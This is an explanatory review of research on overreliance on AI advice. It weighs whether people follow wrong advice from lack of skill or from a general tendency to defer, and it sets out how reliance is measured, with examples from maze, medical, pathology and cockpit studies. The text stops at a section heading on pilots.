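# Overreliance on AI Advice: Lack of Skill or a General Tendency to Defer?

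## Two explanations for following wrong AI advice

Overreliance on AI advice means following wrong advice from an AI system when one could have done better without it. Psychologists began studying the problem in the 1990s among pilots in computerised cockpits, and researchers later found it in medicine, military work, hiring and public administration. Researchers still disagree about whether people do this because they lack the knowledge or judgement to spot the error, or because people in general, including experts, tend to defer to confident automated advice.

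Suppose a man on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot confidently says yes, and he takes it without reading the leaflet, which warns people on blood thinners about bleeding. He may have known too little about the drugs to spot a mistake that a pharmacist would have caught. Or he may have deferred to the chatbot as people generally tend to, in which case a pharmacist at the end of a long shift might also have accepted the answer. His behaviour fits both explanations. To choose between them, we would need to know what he would have done without the chatbot and how better-informed people respond to its advice.

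His mistake is a commission error: he acted on wrong automated advice. An omission error is the failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist hands over two drugs that clash because the prescribing software showed no alert. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice and neglect contrary information. Automation bias requires such information to be available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis, points out that a pilot who follows a bad instruction may show automation bias if the instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. In the ibuprofen case, the leaflet provided the contrary information.

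People also make the opposite mistake of giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. This is called algorithm aversion, and it often sets in after someone sees the machine make a mistake, even if the machine still does better than people. It is therefore too strong to say that humans simply obey computers. Following advice also doesn't always show trust in it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system, from overreliance, which is behaviour and may also come from a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision.

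### What a user may lack

The skill explanation covers several shortcomings. The most obvious is that the man lacks domain skill, meaning accuracy at the task without AI, because he knows no pharmacology. He may also lack knowledge of AI. Chatbots can produce fluent, confident statements that are false, and someone unaware of this has less reason to check the leaflet. Finally, he may misjudge his own abilities. He may give up a sound judgement too easily because he underrates it, or skip a check that would have caught an error because he overrates his ability to spot one.

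A person can have one of these shortcomings without the other. A senior pharmacist may never have used a chatbot, and a software engineer who knows how language models fail may know nothing about bleeding. So a study that finds experts following wrong advice does not by itself refute the skill explanation, because the experts may have had only one of the skills they needed.

Some of what looks like poor judgement in the user also depends on what the product displays. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people's confidence in the models' answers generally matched the answers' actual accuracy less closely than the models' own internal confidence did. The gap narrowed substantially when the researchers chose the type of explanation to suit the model's confidence, which gave users a better signal without teaching them anything new about the subject.

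### Why people in general might defer

One proposed explanation, from the line of research that began with the cockpit studies, is that people save effort by relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information and cross-checking it. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, students made 65.8% more commission errors and 33.3% more omission errors when the system gave wrong advice than when they had no advice. They made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

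Another mechanism is authority, where people treat the machine as a better judge than themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues in which 84 students rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they believed it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. They also describe work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, yet trusted it more when given an explanation of why it might err. This suggests that more information about a system may not by itself make people more careful.

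Unlike cockpit alarms, language models can write fluently or confidently, which people may take as a sign of accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a user study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In a small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations in view, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predicting a model's answers is a different task from catching its errors, so this is only indirect evidence that people mistake fluent or confident wording for accuracy.

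### When following advice is a reasonable bet

A third possibility is that the user is acting sensibly. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 times in 100, checking an answer takes two minutes, and fixing a mistake takes half an hour. Checking a hundred answers would take 200 minutes and save at most 60, so a sensible person will not check, and will follow the two wrong answers. If a mistake could mean missing an internal bleed, the same calculation favors checking.

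In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) theorize that people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing effort and time against rewards such as money or a good result, partly without being aware of it. They can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer. They pick the strategy that seems most worthwhile, so overreliance should fall when checking takes less time or effort, or when a right answer becomes more valuable.

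They tested this on 731 online workers, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right on 80% of the mazes. People working alone in pilot tests were right on 83.5%, so the AI was no more accurate than they were. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Random guessing would produce a rate of 25%.

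When the AI gave only a suggested answer, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. In some conditions the AI also drew its proposed route on the maze, and a wrong route ran through a wall. These drawings made no detectable difference on easy and medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. People overrelied more when the route was written in words ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to follow, than when it was drawn. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and overreliance was 0% among the 15 people who saw this version.

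Participants in a further study also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Each solved some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for fifty cents. Because the AI erred on only a fifth to a quarter of the mazes, perfect checking was worth a fraction of a cent per maze at the lower rate and ten cents or more at the higher one. In the last study, participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for help from an AI that explained its answers with drawn routes than for one that used written routes, which were harder to follow.

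The bonus result is the most informative evidence in the dispute about skill. A fifty-cent bonus does not improve anyone's ability to solve mazes, so the people who accepted fewer errors when offered it already had some ability they were not using. The blue routes count against blind obedience because people rejected the machine's advice once its error was obvious, though this evidence comes from only 15 people. The effect of difficulty is more ambiguous, because a larger maze takes more effort to check and is also harder to solve unaided. The researchers expected explanations to matter differently to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that the need for cognition questionnaire measures, but found no such pattern on the hard mazes.

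Mazes are also a favorable test of the theory. They need no expertise, the stakes were small, and every wrong suggestion with an explanation had a visible flaw. Outside the laboratory, people often skip even easy checks. In a question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants opened any of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own fact-checking study, the evidence appeared in the same window as the AI's verdict, and the 208 online workers overwhelmingly named it as the most useful information they had. This is roughly what the cost-benefit account predicts.

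### What is wrong with deferring

Following advice can be a good bet, so Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias to explain when it becomes a fault. In weak bias, the user never consults the evidence against the advice, which Jovchevski and colleagues regard as negligence when much is at stake. In strong bias, the user has considered that evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard this as deference, meaning that the user treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own simply because it comes from the system.

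Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts abandoned their own assessment and adopted the AI's contrary one. Of these switches, 29 improved the estimate and 38, about 7% of all 560 estimates, replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one.

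Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. They therefore reject the objection that those experts were simply unsure and did well to listen to a system with a good record. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain too few such applicants, which is a specific reason to distrust it in this case, but still accepts its high-risk label because it is usually right.

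The loan officer's case is good evidence of bias, but the pathologists' is weaker. The reported figures don't show that the pathologists had a comparable reason for distrust, and their 38 harmful switches differ from their 29 helpful ones only in outcome. Those totals make switching a bad habit on balance, but no single switch reveals this. Jovchevski and colleagues concede something similar when they write that one mistake need not lower a person's overall trust in a system, and that the trouble begins when someone keeps deferring as the errors accumulate.

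The moral objection concerns both the user's autonomy and the patient. A radiologist acts against their own belief if they think a nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker needs investigation but discharge the patient because the system called it benign. Where institutions make it hard to disagree and skills fade from disuse, operators may also stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. As for the patient, we keep a human in such decisions to weigh the reasons that bear on the case, and the system usually being right is not one of those reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues still accept deference as rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks whose results people cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time.

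Their definition of automation bias also does not exclude errors caused by a lack of skill. They propose that evidence counts as accessible if a person could recognise it as contradictory with full effort and the expertise that the role requires. Because this standard depends on the role rather than the person's actual training, a radiologist too poorly trained to know what irregular edges mean could be classed as showing automation bias.

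### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about how often people follow wrong advice.

| Explanation | As skill rises | Among the most skilled | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Falls | Near zero on cases they would get right alone | Training in whichever skill is missing |
| General tendency to defer | Falls little or not at all | Clearly above zero | Easier checks, plainer signs of doubt; subject training does little |
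| Reasonable reliance | Falls where skill makes checking quicker | Above zero where errors are rare or cheap | Higher stakes, cheaper checks, evidence of the system's errors |

The two explanations make overlapping predictions about experts and novices. If experts follow wrong advice less often, they may know more, or they may just check faster. If both groups follow it equally often, experts may share a general tendency to defer, or they may know as little about AI as everyone else. Incentives separate the explanations better, as the maze bonuses show. Warnings are harder to interpret. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information generally reported less trust in chatbots, relative to ordinary search, than people who saw a generic disclaimer. A mechanistic explanation had no significant effect. The study measured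 trust, though, and people who distrust chatbots in general can still follow a particular piece of wrong advice.

The right remedy depends on why people follow wrong advice. If they lack skill, employers should train users and select them carefully. If they are saving effort, designers should make answers quick to check, and if they respond to tone, designers should change how a chatbot words its answers. European law already reflects both explanations. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which fits the skill explanation. The European Commission's *Article 14* text names automation bias and requires providers to supply such systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of it, which treats the tendency as something competent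 people have too. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They also note that the Act places the explicit duty of awareness on providers, although the organisations using the systems control workload and training, which also affect the bias. They warn that countermeasures may push overseers to reject good advice. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and in matters such as fair hiring there may be no agreed right answer to judge the overseer against.

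## How overreliance is measured and how skill distorts the measures

To distinguish overreliance from mistakes people would have made anyway, researchers need an unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of the same or comparable people on the same task without AI. They also have to account for skill when they compare people, because some common measures make an expert look more deferential than a novice who responds to advice in the same way, and others make the expert look less deferential.

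### Answering before or after the advice

In a judge-advisor design, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Suppose a radiologist calls a scan clear, the AI wrongly marks a tumour, and the radiologist changes the report. The researcher can see that wrong advice replaced a right answer. If the radiologist had reported a tumour from the start, the final report would be the same, but the AI would not have caused the mistake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference also matters ethically, because talking a competent person out of a right answer differs from confirming an error they would have made anyway.

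The alternative is to show the advice together with the question. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this because many people at work never decide on their own before the system gives its recommendation. People may also stick to their first answer. If researchers randomly assign a separate group to work without AI, they can measure how much wrong advice lowers accuracy on average, but they cannot tell which errors the advice caused.

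Asking for a first answer also makes people look at the evidence. That is a drawback when a study is about people failing to look, as the one on medical students and their prescribing system partly was. Omission errors are even harder to study this way, because asking for an answer alerts people that there is something to judge. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

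In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing the AI's advice and 4 showed the advice from the start, so some did both. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices. The evidence therefore comes mostly from novices who had already given an answer, with little from experts who saw the advice immediately. Some experiments also let participants choose whether to open a chatbot, so those who see wrong advice are a self-selected group. Some professional decisions have no agreed right answer to score against.

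### Formulas for following advice

The deference rate is the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's answer. It appears in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) under the name "switch fraction":

deference rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements with the AI

Researchers leave out cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's, because they cannot tell whether the advice had any influence when the person keeps that answer. But wrong advice can also reassure people about a mistake they would otherwise have reconsidered, and leaving out agreements misses this effect. A cruder measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. It is high whenever a person and an AI happen to reach similar answers independently.

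When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight is the shift of 15 divided by the gap of 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it doesn't measure accuracy. If the right answer is 50, a weight of 0.5 gives exactly that answer, while a weight of 1 leaves the person as far off as before. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 may come from people who always meet the AI halfway or from people who adopt half of its answers outright and ignore the rest.

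The deference rate and the weight of advice both measure how much people rely on advice, whether it is good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two cases by sorting disagreements into four outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
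| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

One minus relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice. Of these measures, it comes closest to overreliance in the strict sense, because the person's first answer shows they could have done better without the AI.

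The two rates are most informative together. Someone who switches in a random 40% of disagreements has a relative AI reliance of 0.4 and a relative self-reliance of 0.6, which sum to 1. A sum above 1 means that the person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and so has some ability to tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 participants, in which explanations helped people accept good advice (relative AI reliance) but made no significant difference to how often they rejected bad advice (relative self-reliance). In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment with 274 participants, explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, yet people who saw them relied more on the AI's wrong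 answers.

Final accuracy alone would not reveal such differences. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a user follows a random 70% of its advice. The user will be right 58% of the time. If the user follows a random 90% instead, accuracy rises to 66%, but the share of questions on which they follow wrong advice also rises, from 21% to 27%. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation or a training course can improve decisions merely by making people follow the AI more often.

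### A novice and an expert who defer equally

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is wrong, a novice working alone would get 50 right and an expert 90. Both switch to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where they first disagree with it.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong without AI | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers given up for the AI's wrong one | 20 | 36 |
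| Wrong in the end | 70 | 46 |
| Fall in accuracy | 20 points | 36 points |
| Deference rate | 40% | 40% |

Counting final errors wrongly makes the novice look more deferential than the expert, since the novice would have made most of their 70 errors anyway. If deference is measured by the fall in accuracy, the expert wrongly looks more deferential because they had more right answers to lose.

The same arithmetic holds for any level of skill. If *p* is accuracy without AI and *d* is the deference rate, the final error rate on these questions is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), and accuracy falls by *p* × *d*. Dividing this fall by *p* gives the deference rate, which is 0.4 in both examples (20 ÷ 50 and 36 ÷ 90). Researchers who show advice from the start can use the accuracy of a comparable group that worked alone as *p*. The result will be too low if wrong advice sometimes prompts people to correct their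 own mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance in their maze experiments as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. On yes-or-no questions, this is the same as the final error rate. The measure suited their purpose because they compared different explanations and bonuses across groups with similar average skill, but it would be misleading for comparing skilled people with unskilled ones.

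An odds ratio that Cabitza and colleagues proposed for automation bias has the same weakness. As Casolin and colleagues set it out, it combines the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice with the number that they kept, where *N* is the number of all cases with AI:

[given up ÷ (*N* − given up)] × [(*N* − kept) ÷ kept]

The novice gave up 20 right answers and kept 30, for a ratio of about 0.58. The expert gave up 36 and kept 54, for a ratio of about 0.48. By this measure, the novice again looks more biased.

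### Why counting only disagreements is not enough

The deference rate works in this example because the AI is wrong on every question and both people respond to it the same way throughout. In ordinary use, the AI is usually right, and experts and novices disagree with it on different questions.

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 questions and its errors are independent of the novice's and the expert's. The novice will disagree with it on 50 questions, and the AI will be right on 40 of those. The expert will disagree with it on only 26, and the AI will be right on 8. Suppose also that both switch to the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. The novice's deference rate is then 60% and the expert's about 35%, although both respond the same way to good and bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates avoid this distortion because they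 measure responses to right and wrong advice separately.

These measures do not correct for difficulty. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Working alone, the novice gets all the easy ones right and guesses 25 of the hard ones correctly, while the expert gets all 100 right. After seeing the AI's advice, both switch to its wrong answer on 10% of the easy questions they had right and 60% of the hard ones. The novice has then given up 20 of 75 right answers, or 27%, and the expert 35 of 100, or 35%. The expert looks more deferential because a larger share of the expert's right answers were on hard questions. Researchers can deal with this by comparing people on the same questions or by estimating how hard each question is.

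Even when two people answer the same question correctly, one may know the answer and the other may have guessed. A novice who gets half of all yes-or-no questions right may be guessing every time, and it is reasonable to give up a guess for the answer of a system that is usually right. An expert who gives up something they know makes a worse mistake, but if the system is wrong, both cases count equally as harmful switches. Researchers can ask people how confident they are in their first answers, but this only helps if people are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

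Skill is also hard to measure. Many studies use a short test or a proxy such as years of experience. Suppose half of the participants are novices who get 50% of questions right and half are experts who get 90%, and the researchers classify anyone who passes at least two of three test questions as skilled. Half of the novices will be classified as skilled. If novices defer in 60% of disagreements and experts in 20%, and everyone disagrees with the AI equally often, the researchers will record deference rates of about 58% for the unskilled group and 34% for the skilled group. They will measure a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 40. So a study may find only a weak link between skill and deference because it measured skill poorly, rather than because experts share a general tendency to defer.

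### How much people rely and how well they choose

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to a contradiction. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too little, yet in several such experiments most of the lost accuracy came from following wrong advice. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it.

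They treat the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ, which is the same as the deference rate.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. The AI is right on 12 and the user on 8, so always following the AI would score 12 and never following it would score 8. Guo and colleagues call the higher of these two scores the rational baseline.

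The ideal decision-maker looks at each case and both answers, then chooses the answer more likely to be right, without needing a fixed policy. Their expected score is the rational benchmark. If the evidence always shows which answer is right, the benchmark is 20 points, and the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements. This rate, 60%, is the appropriate reliance level. Following the AI more often than that is overreliance, and following it less often is underreliance.

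Suppose the real user follows the AI on 15 of the 20 questions and scores 13. To find out how the user lost 7 points, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if also required to follow the AI 15 times. The ideal decision-maker would accept all 12 correct pieces of advice and 3 wrong ones, and keep the user's own correct answers on the other 5 questions, for a score of 17.

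The 3 points between 20 and 17 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The 4 points between 17 and 13 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that anyone could gain over the baseline, here 8 points. If *R* is the rational benchmark, *R*₀ the baseline, *R*ₘ the benchmark at the user's own reliance level and *B* the user's actual score, then:

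reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

Suppose again that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that neither the novice nor the expert has any clue beyond their own answer about when it errs. When the novice disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 40 cases out of 50. When the expert disagrees, it is right in only 8 out of 26. The novice should therefore always switch, and the expert never should. If both switch in 40% of their disagreements, their deference rates are identical, but the novice relies on the AI too little and the expert too much.

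Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online workers answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, so they mainly needed to see when the AI was likely to be wrong, and persuading them to trust it less overall would have helped little.

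Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's advice and those who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, answering first lowered reliance loss, meaning that it brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal. But discrimination loss was slightly higher, so answering first did not help people choose which advice to follow. Results from one of these designs may therefore not carry over to the other.

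People may fail to tell good advice from bad because they lack the skill or because, like some of the maze participants, they did not check. Discrimination loss can therefore include more than missing skill, so comparing it with reliance loss does not fully separate a lack of skill from a general tendency to defer. The size of the discrimination loss also depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed this person knew how each case in the data turned out, so their figure is an upper limit that includes errors nobody could have foreseen. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases together.

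### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, instead estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with an AI. They used answers that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. Some participants had to give a provisional answer before using the chatbot, and others could use it immediately.

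The model gives the probability that person *i* answers question *j* correctly:

alone: Pr(right) = logistic(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: Pr(right) = logistic(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

Here θᵢ is person i's ability alone and κᵢ is their ability with AI. Question j has difficulty βⱼ for people working alone, and γⱼ is the change in that difficulty when they have AI. The logistic function turns ability minus difficulty into the probability of a right answer, which is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one point higher. About 20 people answered each question, which lets the model estimate difficulty separately from ability. A person who happened to get hard questions therefore does not look less able than they are.

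People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. The estimated average gain from AI was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The statistical model predicted new answers clearly better when it treated solving problems alone and solving them with a chatbot as separate abilities than when it used a single ability for both, so the two skills are different.

The strength of the relationship between the two abilities is less certain. Riedl and Weidmann estimated a correlation of 0.34 for the whole sample and 0.64 for participants who had answered six questions alone. With only three questions, the typical uncertainty about one person's ability (0.91) was larger than the spread between people (0.85), so noisy testing may explain part of the difference between the two correlations. Even a correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained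 by ability when working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann also studied perspective-taking, or theory of mind, which here means working out what the AI knows and can do and writing one's messages accordingly. A language model, GPT-4.1, scored each participant's messages for perspective-taking on a scale from 0 to 5. The score predicted performance with AI but did not reliably predict performance alone. On the log-odds scale, each extra point was associated with a gain of 0.40 when people worked alone (95% interval −0.16 to 0.99) and a further 0.65 when they had an AI (0.02 to 1.26). Perspective-taking therefore probably matters more with an AI, but the intervals are wide, and it may also help people working alone. The further gain was larger, at 1.53, when the scoring covered only reasoning about the AI's knowledge and abilities.

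The broader score also gave credit for greetings and thanks. More seriously, GPT-4.1 scored the same messages that had produced the chatbot's answers, so a clearly written question could lead to both a high score and a good result. Perspective-taking still predicted better replies when Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, spelling and complexity of the messages, but they accept that they cannot show it made the replies better.

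Ability with AI is also much broader than the ability to resist wrong advice, since someone can do well by asking good questions. The participants who gave a provisional answer first provide more direct evidence about deference. In 1,395 cases, either their answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The rate at which they kept their own right answers and the rate at which they adopted the AI's right answers added up to 1.47. Random switching would give 1, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. However, Riedl and Weidmann classed the AI as right or wrong by its usual performance on each question, not by what it told that particular user.

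They also used the fitted model to simulate how often people would be right alone but wrong with AI. With GPT-4o, this happened on 6.2% of questions for the least skilled third of participants and 9.5% for the most skilled third. The rate was roughly the same for all three groups, at 14% to 16%, when counted only over questions that people would have got right alone. The novice and the expert in the example above differ in the same way. But these are simulated answers, not observed changes of mind. About two thirds of these cases with GPT-4o also arose on questions where the AI was right, so most of them were not overreliance.

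Riedl and Weidmann separate judgement from deference in experiments that show advice from the start and so record no first answers. They reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues, which included 1,338 people who saw AI advice on every question. They measure judgement as a person's average accuracy across right and wrong advice, and deference as half the difference between the person's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, both in log-odds. People varied about half as much in deference as in judgement when they classified book reviews, and nearly as much on beer reviews and LSAT questions. If there is a general tendency to defer, it is much stronger in some people than in others.

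None of these people also worked alone, so the data cannot show whether the less skilled ones deferred more. Skill also affects the measure itself. If the novice and the expert both switch in a random 40% of disagreements, the novice scores about 0.85 and the expert about 1.30, so the expert again looks more deferential. The AI was also wrong on only seven or eight questions per task, so the results can depend on which questions those were. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for this, they still found harm from wrong advice on all three tasks, but on the LSAT they could no longer be confident that people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

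### Effects over repeated exposure

All of these measures treat skill and deference as fixed during an experiment, but people who use a system every day may come to trust it more, tire of it or forget how to work without it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance changes over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour.

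Wang and Baiocchi propose that trials measure four effects. Suppose a hospital trial has run for six months. This month, doctors who have never had the AI get 80% of diagnoses right, and doctors who have it for the first time get 86%. Doctors who have had it all along get 82%, and doctors who had it until last month get 76%.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use now, against never | +6 points |
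| Habituation | Use all along, against first use now | −4 points |
| Global | Use all along, against never | +2 points |
| Skilling | Use until just now, against never | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A trial that compared only doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never did would find a small benefit, but it would not show that the benefit had been three times as large at first or that doctors had become worse at working alone.

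Wang and Baiocchi suggest a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the AI throughout the trial and some never to have it. Others receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In each period, the researchers can compare people with different histories of use.

Many trials instead randomize whether the advice is shown in each case. Everyone then gets used to the AI, but less than they would under constant use. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model in which people increasingly agree with the AI as they use it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, people see its advice in half of all cases, and constant use would eventually raise their agreement with it by 20 percentage points. A long trial would then understate the AI's effect on accuracy by 6 percentage points.

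In this model, people come to agree with the AI more whether it is right or wrong. As long as it is right more than half the time, their average accuracy goes up, and researchers who record only accuracy will count growing automation bias as an improvement. They would also have to track how often people follow wrong advice in each period. A negative habituation effect is also ambiguous, because people may have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which.

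The design needs many participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong and about 3,700 when habituation was weak. The design also assumes that the system stays the same and gives a single recommendation, but language models write long answers that depend on the user's questions and may adapt to the user over time.

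The skilling effect complicates the study of overreliance. If months of assistance have weakened a doctor's skills, a test taken before the trial will overstate what the doctor can now do alone. Some errors that look like overreliance will then be errors the doctor would now make without advice.

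## Pilots and students with faulty cockpit aids

The idea that experts and novices share automation bias goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran parallel experiments on airline pilots and university students in the 1990s, partly at NASA. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) wrote that automated aids often short-circuit the way "even very experienced decision makers" do their work. They cited omission and commission errors in pilots' own reports, flight simulations with pilots and experiments with students. This evidence showed that both groups make such errors, but reviewers later drew the stronger conclusion that neither expertise nor training prevents them.

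### Students with an imperfect monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer monitoring events for them and people who did it without one. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this and four other experiments. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, a computer also announced these events and said which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

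Each student faced 100 events. The computer handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The gauges or map contradicted all 6 wrong instructions, but students with the computer followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all 6.

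A lack of domain skill cannot explain these errors, because comparable students without the computer caught 97% of the same unannounced events. Skitka's averages imply that these students also handled almost all of the events on which the computer gave the other group wrong instructions. The students with the computer estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. They therefore had good reason to check the gauges.

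The computer still raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, because it was usually right. The students were also taking part for course credit, so they had little reason to check every message. Their behaviour therefore fits both reasonable reliance and a general tendency to defer, although checking a message took only a glance at a gauge on the same screen.

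Students who said the computer let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) likens this to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Students who thought the computer often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44). Knowing about the computer's faults may have protected them, but they gave their estimates after the flights, and those who had checked the gauges more often would have discovered more of its mistakes.

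### Pilots and the false engine fire

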